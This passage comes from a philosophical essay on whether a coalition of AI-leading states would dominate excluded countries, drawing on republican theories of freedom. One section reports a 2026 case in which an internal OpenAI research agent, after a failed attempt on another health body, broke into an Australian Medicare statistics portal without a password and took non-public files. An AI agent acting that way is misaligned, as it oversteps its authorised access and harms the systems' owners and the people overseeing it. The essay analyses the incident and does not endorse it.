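International institutions could help with such problems, but Laborde and Ronzoni complain that these often "amplify, rather than bind, interstate power". In the passage Lovett quotes, they say powerful countries shape the institutions to suit themselves, while weak states have little choice but to join, have little influence once they are in, and often have to give up domestic policies. Lovett's example is the World Trade Organization. If its rules stop a poor country from pursuing the policies it needs to develop, they may also stop it from becoming a free republic. Laborde and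 Ronzoni don't favour withdrawal, however. According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, they consider international institutions necessary to prevent domination among states, but want states to keep control of them. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, adds that such institutions should control informal imbalances of power without concentrating too much power themselves.

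Neither of them writes about AI, but their complaint fits one part of Amodei's plan. He wants staying outside the coalition to become less and less attractive. If this works, a country that joins late will have had little choice, and it will accept rules that the founders wrote for themselves. It might therefore still be dominated after it joins. A country that enters the European Union also accepts a large body of law that it had no part in writing, but it then gets votes, judges and in some matters a veto. Amodei's essay doesn't describe anything comparable for latecomers.

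### A country that rents its public services

Suppose the invented country of the previous section chose to rent its AI from the club ten years ago. Its hospitals now use the club's models to read scans, check prescriptions and plan operations, and its tax office uses them to assess returns and detect fraud. The clerks who did this work have retired. The hospitals could manage without the models for perhaps two weeks and the tax office for three months, but a substitute would take at least five years to build, because the club restricts chips and many of the best engineers have moved abroad. The club's governments set the terms of access, and the country has no say in them.

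Nobody has threatened the country, and the service is excellent, but Pettit and Laborde would both still call this domination. Pettit wouldn't need Laborde's theory to object, because if a club government can order its companies to suspend the service, it can take away options that the country can't replace in time. Pettit also thinks multinational corporations should not dominate a people, so the companies themselves would worry him if they could suspend the service at will.

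They disagree if the club removes that power. If it installed copies of the models on servers inside the country, which nobody abroad could switch off, and signed a contract that an independent court could enforce, Pettit's main complaint would largely disappear. But the country's parliament might then vote to replace part of its income tax with a land tax. The models might be unable to value land there, and the supplier, which has forty larger customers, might say the work will take three years. Or the club might adopt a safety standard designed for its own hospitals, and the next version of the model might stop recommending a cheap treatment that the country's rural clinics depend on but hardly anyone in the club still uses.

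Nobody in these cases is trying to control the country. Pettit could say that the country lacks a resource, as it might lack engineers or oil, and that this is different from being at somebody's mercy. He might add that the country can still tax land by hand, though slowly and badly. Laborde and Ronzoni would more likely say that the state has lost part of its ability to govern itself. If the rural clinics couldn't treat their patients, Laborde could also reasonably call the arrangement capability-denying.

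Pettit's and Laborde's remedies would differ too. Lovett lists three ways to reduce domination: giving people better opportunities, making power less unequal, and restricting its use through reliable rules. The contract and the local servers mostly restrict how the club uses its power. On Laborde's view, the better remedy is to make power less unequal, for example by helping the country to train its own models or by giving it a second supplier. This threatens the club's purpose much more directly than Pettit's remedy does, because the club exists to prevent wider access to frontier AI. There may be room for compromise, since a system good enough to assess tax returns needn't be good enough to design weapons.

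Suppliers already treat countries differently. In SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh complains that the developer of one advanced model gave it to no banks outside the United States, so Australian banks could not use it to help fix their systems. The developer may have had good reasons for a narrow release, but the Australian banks had to accept the decision either way. Meanwhile, in Walsh's view, cyberattacks were growing worse as frontier models improved.

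### Whether domination needs a culprit

Mark Rigstad argued in 2011 that Pettit's theory misses cases of this sort. He says Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and expects too much of self-sufficient states as protectors of freedom at home. He also thinks Pettit looks only for domination that identifiable agents impose on purpose or through negligence, and so overlooks its structural sources. Rigstad concludes that the theory is less egalitarian across borders than Pettit promises.

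The rented hospitals illustrate each point, although Rigstad doesn't discuss AI. The club's models may have learned partly from scans of the country's patients, and the country's doctors may have corrected the models' mistakes for years, so it would be odd to treat the country and the club as strangers who could have left each other alone. The country's government can hardly protect citizens from one another if it can't run its own tax office without help. The supplier with forty larger customers wasn't necessarily negligent in serving them first.

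Pettit has said things that soften the contrast. Enroth cites a 1997 passage in which Pettit counts environmental damage as a loss to republican freedom, even when it is inadvertent or results from many innocent acts. Pettit may mean that such damage leaves people with fewer undominated choices, without anyone dominating them. In 2010 he accepted that any state may now suffer from initiatives by others that would once have been innocent, and he left it to states to settle the limits through debate. A country that depends on the other side for its hospitals would enter that debate at a disadvantage.

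Still, there is a good reason to insist that domination requires an agent, because otherwise the word could come to mean any misfortune. An ageing population, a long drought or a clever foreign competitor can each leave a government with fewer choices, but it seems wrong to say that any of these makes its people unfree in the way a slave is unfree. Enroth makes a related charge of "conceptual stretching", a term he borrows from the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, which means applying a concept to more cases by making it mean less.

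Enroth also points out that Laborde and others switch between two ways of describing domination. They first treat it as a feature of the whole global order, which makes it seem to be everywhere, and then blame rich states, multinational companies or the International Monetary Fund, which gives the victims somebody to complain to. He has a point, because a people cannot address a complaint to a system or negotiate with one.

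The objection is easier to answer if structural domination still requires power over somebody. Then people must have made or upheld the rules, and the rules must leave some parties at the discretion of others, even if no single party designed the result. An earthquake that cuts the country's undersea cable meets neither condition. The slow supplier meets both, at least in part, since it decides whose request to handle first and the club's restrictions are one reason the country can't go elsewhere. Tax competition is harder to classify because governments uphold the rules that let money move, but each may be under the same pressure, with none at another's discretion. It may be better to call that a shared loss of control, which is still bad, rather than domination.

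The philosophers' dispute matters less for a club of AI states than it might seem, because a few governments and companies, known to outsiders, would make most of the important decisions. Someone who thinks that only agents can dominate could still learn from Laborde to ask why those agents have so much power, and whether their replacements would have it too.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

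A 2026 case shows what can happen when the powerful party doesn't know what it is doing. It involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which is run by the government agency Services Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June it tried to get unpublished data from another Australian health body and failed. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

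The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describing the portal's contents as non-sensitive. The delay is what angered the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but OpenAI didn't write to Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an address for public tip-offs. The agency noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. That was about three months after the breach, and OpenAI accounted for all but nine days of the delay.

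The breach looks like interference in Pettit's sense, since the government lost the option of keeping those files to itself. But Pettit holds that interference must be more or less intentional, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended this. The company said it discovered the breach in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity" (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In June OpenAI was rather like Gädeke's visitor to the park, who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, used nearly the same image in November, when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

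Pettit's theory could still cover the breach in two ways. The first is to say that the agent itself did the dominating. It tried one technique after another to reach its goal, so its behaviour was purposeful even if its makers' wasn't. But this approach needs a separate argument that such a system has a will that can dominate anyone. The second, more promising way is to appeal to negligence, which Rigstad's description of Pettit's theory leaves room for. OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards work on the open internet, and took up to eight weeks to notice what it had done.

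The weeks after the discovery fit the theory better than the breach does. From 12 August at the latest until 10 September, OpenAI presumably knew a way into an Australian government server that the government itself didn't know about. OpenAI therefore had a power it knew about and could use, and Australia couldn't check that power without knowing it existed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI thought of using it, and American law and the company's reputation would have given it reasons not to. The power also extended only to the running of one statistics website. But within those limits, Australia depended on the company's good behaviour for four weeks, which is the situation Pettit objects to.

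So unintended interference doesn't seem to be domination merely because the victim has no timely recourse. It may be an accident that calls for an apology and compensation. It becomes something worse when the other party knows about the way in, can use it again and can decide when, or whether, to tell the victim. Staff in Canberra were partly in this position even after the email arrived. The tabled documents show that they worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

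Laborde's theory has a different emphasis but doesn't lead to a clearer verdict. She could point out that no rule obliged OpenAI to report promptly, and that foreign companies had tools that could find weaknesses the portal's owners had missed. This exposure is systemic and would remain even if every company behaved well. But her strongest concept, capability-denying domination, doesn't apply, because Australia is a rich country and nobody there lost a basic capability when an agent read some files about health spending.

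Australia did get recourse later. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government followed in November with plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese gave no direct answer.

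These measures would give Australia a real check on companies that want to do business there, though a weaker one on companies that don't. They would also address the delay, which happened despite good intentions. But Australia is an American ally and a member of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, so its experience shows how a friendly country can depend on a foreign company but offers little direct evidence about exclusion. A small country outside the club would have less leverage over a company because its market would be less valuable, and its prime minister might find it harder to get Altman's attention. It might also have fewer people able to confirm the weakness after a warning, which took Services Australia's security team four days from opening the email.

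## The view that unused power is not in itself a loss of freedom

Pettit and Laborde disagree about where domination comes from, but they agree that people can lose freedom even when nobody interferes with them. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this. They keep the older view that freedom is non-interference, but they count both the interference people meet and the interference they would probably meet if they acted differently. The example of a kind master, who could interfere but doesn't, is much less of a problem for this version. On this view, a friendly club of AI states would take away fairly little freedom.

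### A 1 per cent chance of interference

In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) judge how free someone is to do something by how likely others would be to prevent it if the person tried. An unused power therefore reduces freedom only in proportion to the chance that its holder would use it.

Suppose a country outside the club wants to train its own AI model, and the club could easily stop it. There is a 1 per cent chance that a friendly club would stop the country and a 40 per cent chance that a hostile one would. On Carter and Kramer's view, the country loses very little freedom to the friendly club and forty times as much to the hostile one. Pettit would say that both clubs dominate the country, and to the same degree if they are equally strong.

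Carter and Kramer can also allow for the risk that goodwill won't last. Suppose the chance of interference is 1 per cent under the friendly club and 40 per cent under the hostile one, and there is a 5 per cent chance that an election in a leading member turns the first into the second. The overall chance of interference then rises from 1 per cent to nearly 3 per cent, and that increase accounts for much of what people fear about depending on someone's kindness.

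Carter and Kramer can also explain what is bad about having to please the powerful. On their view, freedom depends on the combinations of actions open to people as well as on single actions. Suppose the club lets the country train a model, and lets it criticise the club, but would shut down the project if the country did both. The club has then closed one of the country's four combinations. A government that trains its model and keeps quiet meets no interference, but it is less free than it would be if the club had no such power. So they agree with Pettit that intimidation and secret surveillance take freedom away. They disagree with him only about a club that could block anything but is very unlikely to want to.

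Carter and Shnayderman accept that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else, but only if the master was extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell the slave or give the slave away, or to die without arranging for the slave's release. They call this condition "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". The equivalent for a club would be goodwill that survived every change of government in its member states. They quote Kramer's advice that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to "minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place". Carter and Kramer might therefore want many of the same limits on a club as Pettit would.

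In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter points out that two definitions of freedom can lead to the same judgments for different reasons. Domination might be a pattern of probable interference, or it might be something else that usually accompanies such interference. The difference matters for AI because unchecked power and interference may have tended to go together only because masters and empires usually wanted something from the people they ruled. A club with abundant AI labour might want less from outsiders and so leave them alone more reliably.

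The republican reply is that freedom must survive a change in what the powerful party wants. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that this view is indifferent to probability. They want protection to make interference as improbable as possible in each situation, including one where the powerful party has turned hostile, however unlikely that is. In effect, they separate the chance that the party turns hostile from the chance that it would then interfere.

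| The club | Chance that it wants to interfere | Chance that it succeeds if it tries | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with nothing to stop it | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Hostile, with nothing to stop it | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Hostile, but facing strong defences | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |

Carter and Kramer focus on the last column, where the friendly club and the hostile club facing strong defences are equal. Lovett and Pettit care most about the column before it. They hold that a country with strong defences is much freer than one that relies on a friendly club, though both run the same risk.

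Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, a dissertation on domination in international politics, tells a story that seems to favour the republicans. The members of a community sleep in a fortified building whose only door locks each evening. A man in an office they can't reach has a button that opens it. In one version, he conscientiously lets everyone in and out. In another, he makes them dance for him first. In a third, he opens the door when it is safe outside, and the community can vote to replace him. Smith thinks the people are much freer with the man they can replace than with the conscientious one.

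That seems right, but Carter and Kramer can agree, because a man who can lose his job is also less likely to start demanding dances. To test their view, we have to suppose that the conscientious man is certain to stay conscientious, so that nobody gains anything by flattering him. It is then harder to say what the people are missing. They might reasonably resent depending on him, but that resentment isn't obviously a sign of lost freedom.

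Republicans also have to avoid defining unfreedom too broadly. Carter and Shnayderman mainly criticize the theory that even a very improbable constraint makes people unfree, whether or not anything checks the person who could impose it. They imagine a man, Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife whenever he naps. If the mere possibility of interference removed freedom, Mark would be as unfree as a slave, and the slave of a kind master would be as unfree as the slave of a cruel one, because neither would have any freedom left.

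Pettit can answer that Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity, since the law would punish her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), revised in June 2026, questions whether it would be enough if 70 per cent of stabbings led to prosecution. Even if all of them did, some people would still get stabbed. Pettit's answer is weaker still between states, because no police force would arrest a large state for sabotaging its neighbour's power station. Many small states are near governments that could do such things and probably get away with it.

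### Five equal states

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Thomas Simpson (2017) argues that on Pettit's definition nobody can ever be free, because for any person there is some group that could overpower them by acting together. This objection does not depend on Carter and Kramer being right about probability.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together but none alone. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two are benevolent, the slave is at the mercy of each benevolent master, because either could change his mind and join the first. If the first master becomes benevolent too, the slave is safer, since two masters would have to turn against him instead of one, but he still depends on their goodwill. Simpson thinks that if Pettit says a single kind master dominates, Pettit must say the same of three.

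Simpson then applies this to free people. A young Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but not two. When an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack, the Dalit is plainly dominated. Later everyone in the village rejects caste, and he draws water without fear. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit doesn't count a powerful person's own convictions as a check on their power. By this reasoning the Dalit is still dominated, and so is everyone else, including presidents and generals.

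The argument is easy to apply to states, though Simpson doesn't do so. Suppose there are five equally strong states, and any three of them together could coerce a fourth. Each state then faces four possible trios among the others. It also belongs to six trios, each of which could coerce the two states left out. So all five states are dominated and help to dominate others, although they are equal and at peace. A treaty wouldn't help, because any three could break it. If this is what domination means, a club of AI states adds little new domination, and non-domination can't be a minimum condition for anything, because no arrangement could meet it.

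Pettit might answer that a group has no powers until it organises. Simpson replies that Pettit's own theory depends on an unorganised group. Pettit thinks citizens escape domination by their government because they could resist it together, in the last resort by revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, and the people as a whole have no spokesman or settled opinions. Simpson compares them to three officials who must turn their keys simultaneously to launch a nuclear strike. Together they have the power to launch, though none of them has it alone. But if the people have this sort of power over the government, they also have it over any one citizen. Everybody is therefore dominated, by the state if the people can't control it and by the people if they can.

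Pettit wants weaker states to band together against strong ones, but this runs into the same difficulty. A coalition that could restrain a club of AI states could surely also bully a small country that belonged to neither.

Simpson concludes that freedom has to rely partly on other people's virtue. Supporters of a club might welcome this conclusion, because depending on the club's self-restraint seems less bad if everyone already depends on someone's. But trusting a few governments that are already working together is different from trusting thousands of neighbours, few of whom could do much without finding willing partners.

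### Which groups can really act

Lovett and Pettit's reply depends on that difference. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people living nearby could successfully attack her together, though none could do it alone. Even two people who wanted to attack her couldn't do it unless each knew that the other wanted to, and both knew of a workable plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out is risky in a healthy society, because a stranger would probably react to the proposal with horror. Lovett and Pettit argue that a group dominates only if it is a "capable team", which means that its members have the necessary mutual knowledge and a plan, or an obvious way to make one, so that they could act as soon as they wanted to.

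They use the same idea to answer the argument about revolution. Citizens may be a capable team against a government that cancels elections, since each can expect others to support a protest, but they are not one against a randomly chosen neighbour. The habits that lead people to protest in defence of a constitution would also lead most of them to oppose anyone who tried to organise a persecution.

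Pettit counts only power that exists now, for groups as well as individuals. This removes some of the domination the five states face, but perhaps not much. Unlike strangers in a park, governments have ambassadors, secure telephone lines and military planners, and three of them could sound one another out in a week. Three governments with a joint command and a plan for blockading their neighbour are certainly a capable team, and three that distrust each other and have never planned anything together are not, but most real groups of states fall between these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the distinction somewhat ad hoc, and reports Simpson's 2019 reply that too many groups would still count as capable.

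The reply also creates a problem in Simpson's first example. Lovett and Pettit have to say that three benevolent masters who have never discussed interfering might not yet dominate their slave. They add that the slave could still have good reason to fear the masters, because they might easily start to coordinate. Sandven (2021), in *The Legitimacy of Border Control*, calls the first point "a striking concession", because the man's being a slave now matters only indirectly.

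Sandven's own reply starts from Laborde's idea of systemic power. The three masters are powerful mainly because the law treats a human being as property and everyone around them respects that law, not because of their combined strength. He explains the village well in the same way. Once caste no longer matters there, a would-be attacker can't tell who might join him and must expect bystanders to give evidence against him. If caste prejudice survives, so that courts don't believe a Dalit's word against a Brahmin's, the Dalit is dominated even if nobody has planned an attack, because attackers can expect to get away with it. On this view, people are dominated only by those whom existing laws and norms put in a position to interfere, not by every group that might conceivably form.

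Sandven applies this to groups of states that control migration together. They dominate certain vulnerable migrants because existing rules let them act far beyond their own borders without answering to anyone. African states do not dominate northern Europeans in this way merely because they could conceivably unite to keep them out. Similarly, the five equal states would be free of systemic domination if no rule made any of them a legitimate target. But a treaty that allowed any three to declare a fourth unsafe and confiscate its chips would expose all five to such domination, even before any three had united.

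Sandven's reply explains slavery better than Lovett and Pettit's does, but it may explain a club of AI states less well, because it depends on courts, witnesses and shared disapproval, which restrain states much less than they restrain villagers. Part of the club's power would come from rules about who may buy chips, but much of it might come simply from superior weapons and intelligence, so a republican probably needs both replies.

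Lovett and Sean Ingham later suggested another way to set aside remote possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the powerful party was not inclined to interfere. In a patriarchal society, the news that a husband was benevolent would change how others treated his wife, and an employer might offer her a job, for example. In a society where people already expect husbands not to interfere, the news would change nothing, so one can ignore the possibility that he might have been a tyrant.

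This gives a fairly practical test for a club. If news that the club would never block an outsider's AI project would lead banks to lend to the project more cheaply and ministers to stop consulting the club's ambassadors first, then its unused power is already affecting how people act. Critics answer that people ignore a possibility when it is improbable enough, so the test may just be Carter and Kramer's view with a probability threshold added. They also describe a husband who could lock his wife in the house, but she is terminally ill and has no wish to go out. Learning that he would never lock her in would change nothing, yet by republican standards he dominates her. A poor country with no AI projects to block might be in the same position.

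### One agent, several dominators or a possible coalition

All these replies require a republican to say what sort of thing the club is. Lovett and Pettit distinguish a group agent, such as a company, from a team. A group agent has procedures for forming judgments and purposes, and can apply those procedures to any issue that arises. A team, such as the participants in a consumer boycott, acts together only for a limited purpose.

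Pettit's 2026 paper draws a similar distinction, using the example of a local council and the lifeguards it hires. The council can make a new plan for any danger to the public, while the lifeguards have a fixed set of plans, for a swimmer with cramp or one carried out by the current. Both could dominate people, but the lifeguards could do so only within their job, for instance if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim.

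The coalition that Amodei proposes looks more like the lifeguards than the council. Its members would keep full authority over their own affairs but share plans for withholding chips and defending one another. As a team, they would dominate outsiders in the matters those plans cover. If the coalition acquired a secretariat, a budget and a vote on how to respond to new threats, it would become more like the council, and outsiders would have reason to worry about many more of their choices. Reformers often want an alliance to have better institutions so that outsiders can hold it to its commitments, but those institutions could also make it better at dominating outsiders.

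The club might instead be several states on friendly terms, each of which dominates outsiders separately. If one member has a large enough lead to coerce outsiders alone, it doesn't need its partners' agreement, so an excluded country would gain little from persuading the other members, or even from the club's collapse. If the members are merely friendly and have no joint plans, they may be only a possible coalition, which on Lovett and Pettit's account does not yet dominate anyone as a group.

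The two views can judge the same voting rule differently. Suppose a club has five members, each with a 40 per cent chance of wanting to block a certain country's project, and the club can act only if all five agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all five want to block it is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 per cent. Carter and Kramer would therefore rate this club about as highly as the friendly one. (In practice allies persuade each other, so the real chance would be higher.) For Pettit, the unanimity rule makes it harder for any single member to dominate, but the five can still block the project together, and the country, which has no vote, is protected only by their failure to agree.

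The answer also affects what an outsider should ask for. If the club is a group agent, the outsider could try to bind it through a single agreement. If the member states are several separate dominators, the outsider would need a promise from each of them, above all from the strongest. If they are only a possible coalition, the outsider should want them not to make joint plans, which is an odd thing to ask of governments whose cooperation on safety it may also want.

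### Inferiority between persons

Niko Kolodny, another critic, thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong and misdescribed it. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he argues that in slavery and caste, people object to being set beneath another person. Pettit describes the theory at length in order to answer it. One person can be another's inferior by being under that person's power, by having less power than that person over third parties, or by receiving less regard for no good reason. Some of these inequalities are harmless because they are brief, easy to escape or limited to one part of life. An untempered inequality, which has none of these features, is a ground for complaint.

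Kolodny holds that only human beings can be inferior or superior to one another in the relevant sense. He thinks saying that a person ranks below a collective body is close to a category mistake, so a club of states could not be anybody's superior. A complaint of inferiority would have to be against the people who run the club, since a state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". But he says that inferiority arises only in genuine relationships. A negotiator from an excluded country who has to flatter a junior official in a club capital might have a strong complaint. It is less clear that a farmer in the same country has such a complaint, although the club's decisions may affect the farmer more.

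Pettit grants that the two ideals draw on the same examples, but denies that inferiority is the main complaint in them. He thinks a slave objects first to being vulnerable to the master, and second to ranking below him. He also points out how much Kolodny's theory depends on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted having the power, even if the law stayed the same. She could also solve it herself by refusing to be submissive, so she would be partly to blame if she didn't.

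In a club, this would mean that officials could fix the problem by being modest and courteous, without giving up any power, and that excluded peoples could fix it by being defiant. Neither seems enough. Pettit may be a little hard on Kolodny, who also wants officials to act for impersonal reasons and answer to citizens, and wants citizens to have equal influence over them. If a constitution enforced those conditions, the two theories would recommend similar institutions. Pettit says it isn't clear whether Kolodny means the conditions as enforceable rules or as moral duties.

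Kolodny's theory covers a complaint that Pettit's can miss. A club could accept limits that left it with no unchecked power over anyone, and still treat outsiders' scientists as second-rate and keep their diplomats waiting. This is a reason to add a complaint about inferiority to the one about domination, but not to drop the complaint about domination, since the farmer may never meet anyone from the club and still be subject to its unchecked power.

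### Looking another state in the eye

If complete protection is impossible, republicans have to say how much is enough. Pettit proposes the "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, allows that republican freedom might be possible on such terms, but finds the protection requirement too vague to say definitely.

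Lovett and Pettit make the test somewhat more precise by explaining that it shows whether a person has enough protection once it is established that someone has the power to interfere with them. They compare it to checking whether the spots have gone after measles, which is informative only if the patient had measles. This is why they can say that the slave of three uncoordinated masters has reason to be afraid but may not yet be dominated. Before applying the test to a club, one would first have to find out whether the club could, for example, disable a country's power grid or cut off its hospitals' software.

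The test also depends on where fear or deference comes from. Pettit doesn't count deference that comes from wanting someone's affection or patronage. So a government that praises the club in the hope of getting a new vaccine early could pass, while one that praises it to keep its banking system running would fail. These motives can be hard to separate, particularly when a country has come to depend on a long-running favour.

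The eyeball test was designed for people, and there is no agreed list of a state's basic liberties. A reasonable version for states might be that a government should be able to refuse the club's requests, criticise it in public and choose its own laws and trading partners, without good reason to fear what the club could do in return. Lovett and Pettit say that people should be secure by the most demanding local standards, but it is unclear whose standards those would be among states. A small country used to living beside a great power may consider it normal to be so cautious that Canadians or the French would find it humiliating.

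Pettit has another test that may suit the club's decisions better. Citizens will often dislike what their state does, such as building a prison near their homes. He thinks they are adequately protected if they have good reason to see the decision as "just tough luck", because a fair system they share in controlling would have reached it without hostility towards them.

Suppose a country votes against the club at the United Nations in March and the club refuses its application for chips in April. If the refusal follows from a published safety standard that the club also applies to its own members, the country might see it as bad luck rather than punishment for its vote. If officials can refuse for any reason they like, the country can't tell which it is. But a published standard would meet only part of Pettit's test, because he also requires the people affected to have an equal share in controlling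 the system, and excluded peoples would have no share.

### What is left of the minimum condition

Simpson's objection defeats a minimum condition that forbids every arrangement under which some group might combine against somebody. The kitchen knife example defeats one that requires interference to be impossible. Republicans can give up both versions without losing much. They could instead say that no state or capable team of states may have power over an excluded people's important choices unless something other than its own goodwill adequately checks that power. The five equal states could meet this condition if they had no plans or rules for use against one another, but a club with joint plans and a very large lead would fail it, however friendly it was.

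Carter and Kramer deny that a power to interfere is a loss of freedom when its use is improbable enough, so no change of definition will satisfy them. If they are right, the minimum condition should be a limit on risk, and a club with a 1 per cent chance of interfering might be acceptable without any outside check. Republicans can fairly answer that nobody knows how to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance, especially decades ahead, and that Kramer himself recommends preventing such powers from building up. This is a good argument for a strong rule against unchecked power, but it makes the rule a precaution, which can have exceptions.

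The most important exception would be a case where someone would have the power anyway. Suppose that without the friendly club, a hostile state would gain the same lead, and there would be a 40 per cent chance that it blocked the country's project. On Carter and Kramer's measure, the club would make the country much freer by cutting the chance of interference from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. A republican who treats non-domination as a minimum condition would still have to reject the club, and a more careful definition of domination does not make that easier to accept.

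## The view that a coalition of democracies is justified despite its power

Supporters of a coalition of democracies struggle to take seriously a rule that would reject it even when the alternative is a hostile state with the same lead. They expect someone to hold overwhelming power over other countries even if republican theorists object, and they care mainly about who it is.

### The case for the coalition

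Amodei expects AI to become the main source of any country's military and economic power. He thinks it "resets the whole game board" of world politics as much as nuclear weapons did, and possibly more. If so, a democracy that gave up the lead would not eliminate this power, because somebody else would continue developing AI and gain it.

The argument is stronger if a small lead tends to grow. Amadori and colleagues explain why some people expect this. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, whoever has the best systems will also improve them fastest, and a gap of a few months could widen until nobody can close it. A republican would probably prefer several rivals of similar strength, who could check one another, but that balance would not last if one rival's lead kept growing. Supporters of a democratic coalition think it has to try to win because losing would be so bad, though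 they don't generally claim to know that it would succeed.

In its account of AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic suggests that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop Chinese developers from evading export controls and from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Even 24 months is shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason for some caution about its estimate but doesn't show that it is wrong.

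Some people fear AI as much as Amodei does but reject the premise that somebody must win. Alex Amadori objects that a coalition trying to get ahead leaves everyone in a race, with the same pressure to cut corners, and does nothing about the risk of war. He wants a worldwide restriction on developing powerful AI. If that were feasible, the best argument for the coalition would fail, since nobody would need to hold the lead. Amodei's supporters can fairly ask who would enforce the restriction, but they should also admit that forming the coalition might speed up the rival it is meant to beat.

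Amodei argues that democracies should lead partly because a tyranny with automated weapons and AI surveillance might never lose power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Amodei fears that an army of automated drones would obey orders that human soldiers might reject, and that AI surveillance could work out the most private details of every citizen's life.

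Republicans ought to share this worry. Such a government would dominate its own people about as completely as anyone can, and they would have no prospect of getting free. But the worry about permanence also applies to the coalition. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could turn an AI lead into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A country with no say in what the leading democracies do has reason to fear that their advantage would be permanent.

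Democracies also answer to their citizens. They have courts, newspapers and opposition parties that can expose a bad policy and sometimes stop it, so a democratic club would probably treat outsiders better than an autocracy with the same lead would. But citizens mostly hold their governments to account for what happens to citizens. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that a democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people, not to everyone whose legitimate interests it seriously affects. They think anyone who gives moral weight to people everywhere should see this as a deep flaw in democracy as usually understood.

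We also cannot assume that the leading democracies will stay democratic. Amodei himself says that existing laws and constitutions are not fully equipped to stop someone from using AI to seize power, so he wants new safeguards in every member state. Amadori and colleagues likewise doubt whether the winner of an AI race could keep its own politics stable. The case for trusting democracies with the lead therefore depends partly on whether they will pass some difficult laws before they get it.

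### Whether a country can refuse to join

Amodei's supporters can also answer the charge of domination by saying that no country has to stay outside the coalition. If any country could join by meeting reasonable standards, those outside would be there by choice, and those that joined would share the benefits.

The strength of this answer depends on how the coalition attracts members. Amodei wants membership to become "more and more attractive" and staying outside "less and less attractive". He presents these as equivalent, but under Pettit's distinction the first is an offer and the second is a penalty.

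Suppose a government rates its prospects out of 100. Before a coalition exists, it can buy chips on the open market, and it rates its prospects at 60.

| What the coalition does | Prospects if the country stays out | Prospects if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Offers new benefits to members | 60 | 80 |
| Offers new benefits to members on more demanding terms, and cuts off outsiders' chips | 20 | 50 |

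The country joins in both cases, so its decision to join doesn't show whether it was free to stay out. When the coalition only offers benefits, the country gains 20 points by joining and could have refused without losing anything. When the coalition also cuts off chips, the coalition's officials can truthfully say that joining raises the country's prospects by 30 points, but the country ends up 10 points worse off than it was before the coalition existed.

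Many of the benefits of membership are simply offers, such as mutual defence and a coordinated response if job losses in one country spread to others. A country that stays outside would miss these benefits but keep what it had, whereas denying it chips and chipmaking equipment would leave it worse off than before. When Amodei writes of making the "costs of remaining outside it clear", he might mean only that outsiders would miss the benefits, but the plan to control the supply chain suggests that he means more.

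A supporter could object that no country is entitled to another's chips, so 60 is the wrong starting point. But Pettit's definition of interference doesn't depend on entitlements, so this objection could show at most that the interference was justified.

The supporter has a stronger case when a country's prospects fall for other reasons. For example, companies in the coalition might become so productive that the country's exporters lose their customers, lowering its score from 60 to 45. Staying outside is then less attractive, but nobody has interfered with the country in Pettit's sense, although Laborde would ask who wrote the trading rules.

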